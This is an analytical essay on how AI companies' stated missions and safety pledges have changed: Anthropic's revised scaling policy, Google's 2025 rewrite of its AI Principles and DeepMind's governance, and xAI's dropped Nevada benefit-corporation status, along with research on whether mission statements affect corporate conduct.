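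Anthropic's best-known operational pledge is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. The policy ties the safeguards Anthropic must have to how dangerous its models could become. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new terms, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

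The old promise depended mainly on what Anthropic's models could do and how good its safeguards were. The new condition also depends on its rivals. Anthropic may continue in a close race, which is when companies are most tempted to skip safety work. If Anthropic and OpenAI are level, OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause does not apply either, so neither company's text requires it to stop.

Anthropic's reasoning is somewhat persuasive. It fits the founders' belief that the company can lead on safety only if it also leads commercially. If Anthropic stopped alone, a less careful company might take its customers and researchers, and the world would get the same dangerous model a few months later. Zvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as making a similar argument. On his reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but thinks that slowing frontier development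 works only if the whole industry does it. Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI.

But every company in the race can make this argument, and it is hardest to refute when the race is closest. Zvi, who generally admires Anthropic, accuses it of "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" in the prospectus. A promise to pause was valuable partly because keeping it would have required a sacrifice. It also gave employees and outsiders a definite commitment to cite if Anthropic went ahead with inadequate safeguards.

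Anthropic did not need to amend its purpose clause to make this change. Developing AI responsibly meant stopping when safeguards fell behind under the earlier policy, but under version 3.0 it can mean continuing because a rival is close. The clause is broad enough to cover both, so someone reading only the certificate would have seen no change between January and March 2026. Stable mission wording is therefore poor evidence that a company's commitments are stable. The one known amendment to the clause has no documented effect on any product or safety decision.

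A stockholder in a lawsuit could still quote the earlier policy as evidence of what Anthropic once thought "responsibly" required. Anthropic would reply that it had learned more since then, and a judge applying the safe harbour would probably accept that explanation.

On the first day of trading, Amodei made a promise that sounded much like the old one. He said Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident that they were safe and under human control, and would not give in to business or political pressure. He attached no condition about competitors, which is hard to reconcile with the version of the policy adopted nine months earlier. He may have meant only that Anthropic would finish its safety work on each model before releasing it, not that it would let a rival pull ahead. He gave no test for how much confidence is enough, and Anthropic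 would decide for itself whether it had reached that point.

He also argued that the money from the listing strengthened the company's resolve. It does make a short pause easier to survive, since Anthropic already had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. A long pause would be harder to survive. The Tech Portal reports that the company had by then committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. The total equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Zvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that most of Anthropic's cloud contracts, which then came to around $450 billion, cannot be cancelled, so the company would have to keep paying for many idle computers.

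## Google DeepMind's mission and Google's revised AI Principles

In February 2025, a year before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Google deleted a list of AI applications, including weapons, that it had said it would not pursue. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, still describes its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. It belongs to an ordinary for-profit company rather than a charity or public benefit corporation, though the lab's founders reportedly spent years trying to give it a separate legal structure.

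### From "solve intelligence" to "build AI responsibly"

Demis Hassabis told Fortune that DeepMind's mission at its founding in 2010 was "solving intelligence" first and then applying the result to every other problem. This is a scientific ambition, with no commitment about how DeepMind would pursue it.

Later changes are easiest to date from the annual accounts that DeepMind Technologies Limited, the laboratory's London company, files with Companies House, the UK's public register of companies. The accounts include a strategic report in which the directors describe the business. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2020 gives the mission as "solve intelligence to advance science and humanity". A year later DeepMind added "benefit" before "humanity", presumably to correct a slip. The filing dates in the table come from Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND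 TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)*.

| Accounts for | Mission in the strategic report | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "solve intelligence to advance science and humanity" | Filed 4 October 2021 |
| 2021 | "solve intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity" | Filed 27 September 2022 |
| 2022 | The same | Signed 28 September 2023 |
| 2023 | "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity and improve billions of people's lives" | 2024 at the earliest |
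| 2024 | The same | Signed 23 July 2025 |

Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, in April 2023. Five months later a director signed DeepMind's *Directors’ Report and Financial Statements* (2023), which still contained the old mission. The new wording first appears in the accounts for 2023, where DeepMind also wrote that the merger "had no impact on the operations of the company".

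The new line adds the word "responsibly" and drops the reference to science. The company's description of its business also moved away from research. Until 2022 it said it specialised in "the research and application of cutting edge machine learning", and from 2023 in developing AI systems for other companies in the group. Someone who believes Google turned a research institute into a product team could cite both edits. The company's academic donations and sponsorships also fell, from £14.4 million in 2023 to £3.9 million in 2024, but this is poor evidence of a change in purpose because it had given only £5.5 million in 2021, under the old wording.

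The laboratory uses a shorter version on its website. Google DeepMind's *Finding humour in AI* gives the mission as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", and the page also describes a team working to build AI "safely and responsibly". The mission line in the accounts omits "safely", as does the one on OpenAI's latest tax return, but the omission seems to have troubled nobody at DeepMind.

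### Two directors and one controlling shareholder

The mission line in the accounts has very little legal force. Section 172 of the UK's Companies Act requires directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, usually its shareholders, and in doing so to have regard to other matters, such as employees, the community and the long-term consequences of their decisions. This duty to have regard is weaker than the balancing duty of a Delaware PBC's directors. If a UK company adopts a wider purpose in its constitution, its directors must pursue it, but a sentence in a strategic report doesn't create that duty.

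DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 names two directors, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan. Hassabis, who then ran the laboratory, was not a director. Other companies in the group headed by Alphabet, Google's parent, employ everyone who works there. All of DeepMind's £1,325 million turnover came from research and development for the rest of the group, and it relied on a written assurance from Google LLC that it would have enough money for the next 12 months. For 2023 it recorded a £175 million dividend to shareholders, which a charity could not have paid.

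DeepMind Holdings has at least 75% of the votes in DeepMind Technologies Limited and can appoint or remove its directors, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)*. If the directors, Yi and Bohan, neglected humanity's interests, DeepMind Holdings could replace them, but it is itself part of Alphabet's group. No trust or charity elects them, and no attorney general supervises them on humanity's behalf.

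### What the founders asked Google for

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Press reports have long described two conditions of the sale: Google would set up an ethics board to oversee DeepMind's technology, and nobody would use it for military purposes. Google has not published the agreement, and DeepMind declined to say who sat on the board. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, says that Suleyman pushed hardest among DeepMind's leaders for an ethics and safety board.

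DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014) documents the change of control. Hassabis, his co-founders Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and the investor Jaan Tallinn resigned as directors on 24 January 2014, and three new directors, including Yi, joined the same day. The founders thereby gave up their seats on the board that could have insisted on whatever Google promised about ethics.

A ban on military use would have been a better promise than the mission wording, because an outsider could recognise a breach. But if the ban was a term of the sale, ordinarily only the parties to the contract could enforce it, and they could agree to drop it. The sellers may have had little reason to enforce it, since they had been paid and the founders now worked for the buyer.

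The founders then tried to make DeepMind independent of Google again. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), citing Mallaby's book, reports that Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards the effort, and that lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree. Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that DeepMind's leaders proposed either a partial spin-out or a legal structure like those nonprofits use. Alphabet called off the talks in April 2021. Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind’s Autonomy Bid* adds that the founders wanted a nonprofit structure as a way to control powerful AI.

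The reports agree on the outcome of the talks but not on their length, which the magazine gives as two years. Both 2021 articles repeat one newspaper's story, so they are not independent sources. Mallaby's book is better evidence because he interviewed Hassabis, but its account is still mostly one side's memory of the negotiation.

One company on the UK register may be a trace of the plan. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND LABS LIMITED (12182055)* records a private company limited by guarantee, incorporated on 30 August 2019. This type of company has members instead of shareholders and is often used by British charities and clubs. Its registration number is only 205 higher than that of DeepMind Holdings, which suggests that Alphabet set up both at about the same time, during the reported talks. Menna's *DEEPMIND LABS LIMITED*, a page built from the register, lists Alphabet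 as the company's first controller and DeepMind Holdings as the next. The company's directors changed in July 2021, three months after the talks ended. It entered solvent voluntary liquidation in June 2023 and was dissolved in March 2025.

The dates fit the press reports well, but the register lists the company's business only as research and experimental development, so its link to the spin-out is a guess. Even if Alphabet created the company for that purpose, it never left Alphabet's control.

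Funding would also have been a problem. Hoffman's $1 billion pledge was worth about £730 million at 2021 exchange rates, enough to cover about seven months of DeepMind's administration expenses, which were £1,254 million that year. An independent DeepMind would have needed Google as a customer or a lot of outside investment, and OpenAI's history suggests that investors would eventually have wanted something in return.

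According to Singh, DeepMind got review by an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes the laboratory's Responsibility and Safety Council as a "longstanding internal review group", co-chaired by its chief operating officer and a vice-president. The chairs are therefore managers at the company whose projects the council reviews, though it may still do careful work. At OpenAI, the chair of the safety committee is not allowed to sit on the board of the business. The same Google DeepMind page says that Google's AI Principles guide the laboratory's approach to risk, so Google now decides the limits on Google DeepMind's military work.

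### The four exclusions of 2018

Google wrote those Principles while employees were protesting against the AI it had built for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. Thousands signed a petition against the work in April 2018, and dozens resigned the next month (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract, and on 7 June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the Principles.

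Google called its original AI Principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Seven were objectives, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias, and these were not very concrete. The list of four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy was more specific.

| What Google ruled out in 2018 | Could an outsider recognise a breach? | What the 2025 text has instead |
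|---|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm | Rarely, because Google could proceed if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks | Almost the same test of benefits against risks |
| Weapons, and other technologies mainly meant to injure people or directly help to do so | Usually | Nothing |
| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | Sometimes, though Google did not identify the norms | Nothing on surveillance, only a general promise to promote privacy |
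| Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Sometimes | Oversight and due diligence that are supposed to keep the work in line with the same principles |

The weapons exclusion came closest to a full operational pledge, but it still allowed Google to do plenty of military business. Pichai wrote that the company would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would look for more such work.

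CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out at the time that he did not specify how anyone would hold Google to the Principles. A later edition of Google's *AI Principles* said under the four exclusions that "this list may evolve". Google had therefore reserved the right to change the list, although a reader might have expected it to grow.

Google cited the Principles in October 2018, when it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit them. It also said it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so the Principles may have cost it less than the contract's size suggests. The Principles did not end Project Maven, because Google had already given up that contract under pressure from its staff.

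### The text of 4 February 2025

The new version of Google's *AI Principles* has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It does not list excluded applications. Under the second heading, Google commits to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in order to match "user goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

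Both versions of the principles mention international law and human rights. In the 2018 version, a conflict with them was a reason to refuse a project. The 2025 version lists them among the things Google's procedures should take into account, along with the goals of the user, who in a military contract is the military. Google does not explain what happens if the user's goals conflict with human rights.

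The 2018 text also used the word "appropriate", promising "appropriate human direction and control", and neither version specifies who decides what is appropriate. Much of the 2018 code was already vague, though the sentences Google removed were specific. Critics in 2025 sometimes overlooked this vagueness and wrote as if Google had replaced a strict code with a vague one.

### A contract to choose drone targets

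Suppose an air force offers Google $400 million for software that analyzes video from armed drones, picks out people who seem to be enemy fighters, and recommends whom to strike. An officer must approve each strike. The air force's lawyers have reviewed the system and believe it complies with the laws of war.

Under the 2018 text, Google should refuse because the software's main purpose is to help injure people. Neither the officer's approval nor the lawyers' opinion changes that purpose. A government's good reasons for fighting wouldn't matter either, since the exclusion has no exception for democracies or self-defence.

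Under the 2025 text, Google could either accept or refuse the contract. To accept, it would have to judge that the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, and it could count among those benefits the lives of soldiers whom the software might save. The officer's approval would serve as human oversight and the legal review as due diligence. Google could refuse if it thought the software made too many mistakes.

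If the contract were changed so that the software only labelled vehicles and buildings in the footage, and analysts decided what to do with the labels, it would resemble Project Maven, and it would be less clear whether the 2018 principles ruled it out. Google could have said that the software's principal purpose was to save analysts' time. Its staff could have replied that labelling a truck for a drone crew directly facilitates an attack on the truck. Under the old exclusion, they would at least have been arguing about that question, and an employee who opposed the work could have cited a sentence of company policy. Under the new text, the employee would have to show that Google had weighed benefits and downsides badly, which is much harder for someone who wasn't involved in the decision.

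### The reasons Hassabis and Manyika gave

Google announced the new text in *Responsible AI*, a blog post by Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president. They gave three main reasons for updating the Principles.

- **AI's spread.** AI had been "a niche research topic in the lab" and was becoming as pervasive as mobile phones, with billions of users and countless organisations building on it.
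- **Common standards.** The G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies had published frameworks for the safe use of AI, so companies no longer had to invent their own.
- **Geopolitical competition.** They wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

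AI's spread is a fair reason to rewrite rules from 2018, because when thousands of customers build on the same model, Google can't easily tell which of them is making a weapon. Hassabis and Manyika added that Google would consider whether a project needed custom technology or could use widely available technology. But the 2018 Principles contained nearly the same distinction alongside the excluded uses, so Google once thought it could apply both.

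The argument based on common standards is weaker. Google cites as an example the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which helps organisations identify and reduce risks. The framework does not specify which products a company should refuse, so it cannot replace a list that did.

The argument about democracies is the only one of the three that bears directly on weapons, and many people find it convincing. If a democracy's armed forces will use AI whatever Google does, they may be safer with Google's than with a worse supplier's. Anthropic's revised pause pledge depends on a similar argument. But Google's argument would justify a much smaller change, such as keeping the weapons exclusion with an exception for democratic governments acting within the laws of war. The new text is not limited to democracies. Nor does the argument justify Google's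 decision to stop ruling out surveillance that violates international norms, which defending democracy should not require.

If the reports about 2014 are right, Hassabis sold DeepMind on condition that nobody used its technology for war, and 11 years later he co-signed the announcement of a policy that allows it. He may have changed his mind as AI became more important to national defence, as many people did. Even so, the reversal would show that a promise is weak when it depends on the people who negotiated it still wanting it.

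### Senators, EPIC and staff

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, published *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) the day after the change. EPIC objected that armies were already using AI in airstrikes and bombings that harmed civilians. It added that President Trump had just overturned his predecessor's executive order on AI safety, so Google was loosening its own rules when there were fewer public rules. It wanted Google to honour its earlier commitments. EPIC quoted the phrase about national security as though it had replaced the exclusions. The phrase is in the blog post, not the Principles, but EPIC was right that the new text no longer rules out weapons.

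Senator Markey's office (2025) released a letter to Pichai dated 19 February, which Senators Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch signed. Their best point was about candour. The blog post announced an update to the Principles but never mentioned that Google had removed the four exclusions, so readers had to compare the two texts to find out. The senators asked seven questions and wanted written answers by 7 March. Some invited a long essay, such as how Google would uphold its commitment to human oversight. Others had a yes or no answer:

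- Was Google developing, or had it deployed, anything that could be considered a weapon?
- Was it working on surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms?
- Would it consult workers, experts and affected communities before developing AI that conflicted with the 2018 Principles?

Google was not obliged to answer the three senators' letter, and it is unconfirmed whether it did. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, Google's spokesperson referred it to the same blog post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). That referral is the company's known public answer to the charge that the post had left something out.

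Staff had been the most effective critics in 2018 and the only enforcers of Google's AI policy, but they had less power by 2025. The senators' letter mentions concerns among current and former employees, but nothing on the scale of the Maven petition followed. *Google’s AI views evolve in an ‘increasingly complex geopolitical landscape’* (Nusca, 2025) suggests one reason. Google had fired dozens of employees in 2024 after protests against a contract with Israel, and Pichai told the rest "This is a business". Employees who had seen the dismissals would be more hesitant to sign a petition.

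### Why Google could delete the list alone

The deletion had almost no direct legal effect. The Principles were only a policy document, so Google didn't need a stockholder vote or an official's consent to change them, and it had no agreement with a regulator like the one between OpenAI and California. A customer could still hold Google to any limit in their contract.

While the pledge was public, it created a small legal risk for Google. If the company had secretly built a targeting system in 2022, a regulator or an investor might have argued that it had deceived people who relied on its policy. Deleting the pledge removes that risk for later work. The law on deception therefore gives a company a reason to withdraw a promise before breaking it. That is more honest than breaking the promise quietly, but it doesn't help people who wanted the promise kept.

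Stockholders had little chance of reversing the decision. They can propose resolutions at Alphabet's annual meeting, but these usually only advise the board. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have also long held just over half of the votes, so together they could defeat a proposal to restore the weapons exclusion even if every other investor supported it. No such proposal is known to have passed.

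Alphabet's directors could also have lawfully kept the exclusion, for instance if they thought weapons work would drive away staff or damage the brand. Google's AI Principles ruled out such work from 2018 to 2025, even though Google was not a public benefit corporation (PBC).

### The Pentagon deal and Hassabis's departure as chief executive

Google has kept the 2025 wording. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* showed the sentence on human oversight unchanged in July 2026. In its annual report on responsible AI in February 2026, Google called the Principles its "north star standards", as PC Gamer reported, whereas in 2018 it had called them "concrete standards". The new description is more accurate because the Principles set a direction but don't rule anything out.

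In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its technology, and several employees said publicly that they had resigned over the deal, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). The deal would not necessarily have breached the old Principles, which allowed military work other than weapons and unlawful surveillance. But they would have required Google to keep its AI out of weapons, either through the terms of the contract or by refusing particular requests, while the new text lets Google decide case by case. The resignations do not seem to have changed the deal, whereas in 2018 Google gave up Project Maven within weeks of dozens of employees resigning.

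On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over its daily running and reports directly to Pichai. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* contains the messages that Pichai and Hassabis sent to staff. In *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, Nolan (2026) spoke to engineers who feared that the laboratory was losing its separation from its parent company. Google disputed this, saying that London remained central and that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

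The engineers may be right about the barrier, but it was never a legal one. Hassabis had not been a director of the London company when it signed its latest accounts, so his move changed nobody's duty to the mission. His influence came from his reputation and Google's need to keep him. Google's assurance about autonomy has no firmer basis, since a company in Alphabet's group can replace DeepMind's directors at any time.

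## xAI and the dropping of benefit-corporation status

Unlike Google DeepMind, xAI put a public purpose in a document that bound its directors. The company, which makes the Grok chatbot, included the purpose in its articles of incorporation and later removed it. It became a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023 and ended that status in May 2024. It continued to describe itself as a benefit corporation in court papers for another year, and the public learned of the change only in August 2025.

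### When xAI gained and lost the status

Elon Musk's xAI began as an ordinary for-profit corporation on 9 March 2023. The Nevada Secretary of State's *Filing History* (2023), printed on 14 April, lists only two documents, the original certificate and an initial list that new companies file. Neither made xAI a benefit corporation.

Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), part of the advocacy group's comparison of AI companies, dates the amendment that created the status to April 2023. If that is right, either xAI filed it in the second half of the month or the state had not yet listed it on the 14th. The Information, a technology news site, reported the status late that year and cited a filing from late November, but that filing may have repeated a status xAI already had. April therefore seems more likely. The status would then have lasted about 13 months, compared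 with about six if it began in November.

The end of xAI's benefit-corporation status is better established. The Future of Life Institute, relying on research by the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), reports that xAI amended its certificate again in May 2024 to terminate the status. LASST and CNBC published the news on 25 August 2025, about 15 months later.

### The purpose xAI named

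According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Jumps on the Bandwagon of Rich Startups ‘Benefiting Humanity’*, xAI said in the filing that its general purpose was to have an overall "material positive impact on society and the environment." This wording comes almost unchanged from Nevada's benefit-corporation law, *Chapter 78B* (Nevada Legislature, 2026), which requires every benefit corporation to pursue a "general public benefit" defined in those terms.

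A benefit corporation may add a specific public benefit to its stated purpose, such as improving human health or advancing knowledge, but no report of the filing mentions one for xAI. The company's known purpose did not mention AI, safety or the long term, so it was even less specific than the purpose clauses of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Nevada's definition requires the company to assess its impact against a third-party standard, which the quoted purpose does not mention. The standard must come from an organisation that has no material financial tie to the company and publishes its criteria and the weight it gives each one. This makes the vague purpose somewhat easier to check, though such standards measure a company's overall social and environmental performance and may not cover whether a new AI model is dangerous.

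### What Nevada requires of directors

Directors of a benefit corporation must consider how their decisions affect shareholders, workers, customers, the community and the environment, as well as the company's ability to achieve its public benefit. They do not have to put any of these first unless the company has said it will prioritize a specific benefit named in its certificate.

If a benefit corporation wants to power a data centre with gas turbines near a town, its directors must consider the effect on the town's air. If they do and decide that faster AI research is worth the pollution, they have probably complied. The townspeople cannot sue under the chapter, because directors owe no duty to people merely because the corporation is meant to benefit them.

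The people who can bring a case are:

- the company itself;
- any of its directors;
- a shareholder with at least 2% of a class or series of its stock when the disputed act took place;
- a person or group with at least 5% of its parent company;
- anyone else whom the certificate or bylaws authorise.

The director's right to sue may have had little practical effect at xAI. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, by Fan and Nguyen, describes Musk as the company's only director, so he would have had to sue over his own decisions.

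The 2% rule applies to a single class or series of shares, so an investor can meet it while owning less than 2% of the company. xAI announced on 26 May 2024 that it had raised $6 billion by selling Series B preferred stock, at a valuation of $24 billion including the new money. An investor with $120 million of that series would have held 2% of it, but only 0.5% of the company. It is unconfirmed whether any of those investors held their shares before the benefit status ended.

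Even a successful plaintiff could not collect damages from the company for failing to create a public benefit. The court could order the company to comply and, if the failure was "without justification", to pay the plaintiff's legal costs. An investor would therefore have to risk a lot of money on a lawsuit that would mostly benefit other people.

Delaware has looser rules for public benefit corporations. It doesn't require them to use a third-party standard or publish a report, and a majority of the voting stock can end the status.

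### The annual report

Nevada also requires a benefit corporation to send its shareholders a yearly report and post it on its website. The posted version may omit directors' pay and confidential information. The report must describe how the company pursued the public benefit and how much it created. The board must also state whether, in its opinion, the company failed in any material respect. The assessment doesn't need an outside audit, but a board that claimed success would have to publish its reasoning.

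The benefit report is due within 120 days of the end of the financial year, or when the company sends shareholders any other annual report. If xAI's first financial year ended on 31 December 2023, the 120-day deadline was 29 April 2024, shortly before the company gave up its benefit-corporation status. No benefit report by xAI is publicly known. The Future of Life Institute quotes the reporting rule but does not cite a report by xAI.

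That is too little to establish a breach. xAI might have sent its shareholders a report that nobody published, or planned to deliver one later with its other annual papers. But a published report would have been the best evidence of what the purpose meant in practice, and there is no other evidence to use instead. xAI is not known to have relied on the public benefit in any decision while it was a benefit corporation, and no shareholder is known to have tried to enforce that benefit.

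### The vote to leave

A Nevada company gives up the status by deleting the sentence in its certificate that says it is a benefit corporation. The formal requirements are fairly strict. At least two-thirds of the votes in every class or series of stock, including normally non-voting stock, must approve the change, in addition to whatever approval an ordinary amendment would need.

For example, a company might have 90 million ordinary shares, all owned by its founder, and 30 million preferred shares owned by investors. The founder owns three-quarters of the company but still needs the votes of 20 million preferred shares to drop the benefit status. Investors with just over 10 million shares, about 8% of the company, could block the change.

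The law lets investors veto the change, but not the people the company is meant to benefit. Investors usually buy stock in an AI company to make money, and if they don't care whether it keeps its benefit-corporation status, the two-thirds rule is only a formality. No official has to approve the change, and the company pays no penalty and need not give a reason.

The chapter also protects investors who dislike benefit-corporation status more than those who value it. When an existing company becomes a benefit corporation, shareholders who object can require it to buy their shares at market value. The section on giving up the status provides no such right to shareholders who invested because of the public purpose.

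The votes on ending xAI's benefit-corporation status have not become public, so it is unclear whether anyone objected. The amendment would have been ineffective without the required majorities, but there is no known challenge to it.

### Whom a company must tell

The chapter doesn't require a company to announce that it has stopped being a benefit corporation. Shareholders would normally know because they vote on the change. A benefit corporation's share certificates must also say "This entity is a benefit corporation", and a company that gives up the status would presumably stop printing those words. Everyone else has to check the state's records.

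Few people seem to have noticed that xAI dropped the status. Fortune (2025) listed xAI among AI companies that were public benefit corporations in an article of 5 May 2025, a year after the status ended. JD Supra's *From Algorithms to Altruism*, a legal analysis written after OpenAI's plans to restructure became known, asked whether investors in companies like xAI were overlooking the risks of a structure that xAI had already abandoned. Fan and Nguyen also treat xAI as a benefit corporation in their law review article, which covers events up to February 2025.

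These mistakes were easy to make, because xAI was describing itself the same way in court.

| Date | xAI's legal status | How a document of that date described it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2023 | Ordinary for-profit | For-profit, in its certificate |
| Late November 2023 | Benefit corporation | Benefit corporation, in a Nevada filing |
| 14 November 2024 | Ordinary for-profit | "a Nevada benefit corporation", in its complaint against OpenAI |
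| 9 April 2025 | Ordinary for-profit | "a public benefit corporation", in OpenAI's counterclaims |
| 22 May 2025 | Ordinary for-profit | "a Nevada benefit corporation", in its amended complaint |
| 25 August 2025 | Ordinary for-profit | Former benefit corporation, in the first reports of the change |

### The status in the lawsuit against OpenAI

xAI joined Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI six months after it had stopped being a benefit corporation. Musk, Zilis and xAI's *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024) nevertheless gives the status on its cover page and twice in the text. One of those passages calls xAI "a public benefit corporation founded by Musk to help accelerate scientific research via AI". It goes on to say that xAI was suing to keep competition healthy and to see that AI development proceeds safely and responsibly "for all stakeholders and society at large". The company was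 therefore using the status to explain why it had come to court. In a verified complaint, moreover, someone swears that the facts are true.

Musk and xAI's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) repeated the description on its cover the following May. OpenAI (2025) did not correct it in its counterclaims, which described xAI in the same words as the earlier complaint, down to the street address. This suggests that OpenAI's lawyers copied the sentence without checking Nevada's records. xAI's correct status would clearly have been useful to OpenAI, since Musk was accusing it of abandoning a public purpose.

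The false description probably made no difference to the case, because xAI's complaints about competition did not depend on what kind of corporation it was. It is unclear how the mistake arose. The lawyers may have worked from an old description, but the filings do not show who knew what.

xAI's change of status differed from what Musk accused OpenAI of doing, because OpenAI was a charity and xAI had always been a for-profit company that raised money from investors. No donor or charity lost anything when xAI changed its certificate. It is fairer to criticise xAI for telling a court that it had a legal commitment to the public when it did not.

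The Future of Life Institute writes that xAI changed its certificate "quietly", which seems accurate. The company has given no known public explanation for ending the status or for continuing to claim it. xAI ended the status in the same month as its $6 billion funding round, but no known document connects the two.

Some critics distrusted the status from the beginning. Gizmodo described xAI as one of several AI start-ups with unusual structures that supposedly benefit society, and complained that none of them wanted to discuss how they benefited financially. xAI's later decision to drop the status only partly supports that scepticism, because it shows that the company did not keep the commitment, but not that anyone there thought it was meaningless in 2023.

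### Understanding the universe

xAI's better-known mission statement never depended on its legal status. Fan and Nguyen quote the company's website, where xAI said that it was building AI to speed up scientific discovery and that its mission was "to advance our collective understanding of the universe". An ordinary company can pursue that aim as lawfully as a benefit corporation can. Nobody reading the sentence before and after May 2024 could have told that xAI's legal duties had changed.

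In that sentence, xAI also promises something different from the purpose in its certificate. Understanding the universe is a scientific goal, and a company could achieve it while doing society a lot of harm. The certificate's purpose was vague, but it at least concerned the company's effect on other people.

### From X.AI Corp. to SpaceX

xAI then passed through two mergers with other companies that Musk controlled. It acquired X Holdings, the owner of the social network X, on 28 March 2025. SpaceX, his rocket company, acquired the parent company X.AI Holdings on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). B2B News' *SpaceX absorbs xAI before IPO* (2026) reports that Nevada's records list SpaceX as the managing member of X.AI Holdings.

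If xAI had still been a benefit corporation, it would have needed a two-thirds vote of every class of stock to complete any merger that ended that status, or to sell nearly all its property outside the ordinary course of business. Because xAI had already dropped that status, neither deal needed that vote.

If xAI had kept the status inside SpaceX, outsiders would still have had little power. The combined company was aiming for a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report cited by B2B News. Investors in the parent, alone or together, would have needed 5% of its stock, worth about $62.5 billion at that valuation, to sue over xAI's public benefit.

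In May 2026 Musk wrote that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company" and that its products would carry the name SpaceXAI (Mint, *Elon Musk is dissolving his AI company. What that means*). Whether X.AI Corp. has formally dissolved is unconfirmed.

SpaceX, which is now responsible for Grok, has made no known legal commitment to a public benefit. The cover of its registration statement describes it only as "a Texas corporation". In the statement, SpaceX also warns investors that Musk will be able to control the outcome of matters requiring shareholder approval, so the company could hardly add a public-benefit purpose to its certificate without his support, or keep one if he opposed it.

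The line about the universe, by contrast, remains. *Making Life Multiplanetary*, an online guide to SpaceX's listing, quotes the mission from the original registration statement of 20 May 2026. SpaceX aims to settle other planets, spread consciousness beyond Earth and "understand the true nature of the universe".

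## Evidence from other companies on whether mission wording changes conduct

xAI dropped its legal purpose and kept its line about the universe, and neither is known to have affected any of its decisions. The wording may never have mattered, but a single company is too little evidence to say so. Adding OpenAI, Anthropic and Google makes only four, and each of them changed its wording while its money, products and rivals were changing too. Researchers have looked for an effect in hundreds of other companies, most of them large and American. They have found little sign that general statements of purpose improve conduct. But companies choose their own wording, so a real effect is hard to detect and an apparent one is hard to trust.

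### Mission statements, profit and behaviour

Management scholars have mostly studied whether mission statements make companies more successful. In *Looking for the value of mission statements*, Desmidt, Prinzie and Decramer (2011) pooled the results of two decades of these studies in a meta-analysis to estimate one overall relationship. Some of the studies had found significant benefits, while others had found no effect or small negative effects. Later reviewers have described the combined result as mixed.

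This research measures financial performance, which is its main weakness for anyone interested in safety. If a company gave up $500 million of revenue to keep a promise about safety, these studies would count that as a failure of its mission statement. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) summarises a 2015 study by Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales that has the same problem. The 2015 study found no association between the values companies advertise on their websites and what the companies are worth.

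Other management researchers compared firms' mission statements with their conduct. Firms that mentioned employees, customers or the community managed those groups no differently from firms that didn't. Fewer firms mentioned social issues such as the environment and diversity, but mentioning these was significantly linked to behaviour. The researchers suspect that firms mention customers and employees because everyone expects it. If they are right, unusual wording is more informative than common wording, and "benefits humanity" has become common among AI companies. The comparison can't show whether the environmental wording changed conduct or whether firms that already cared about the environment wrote it.

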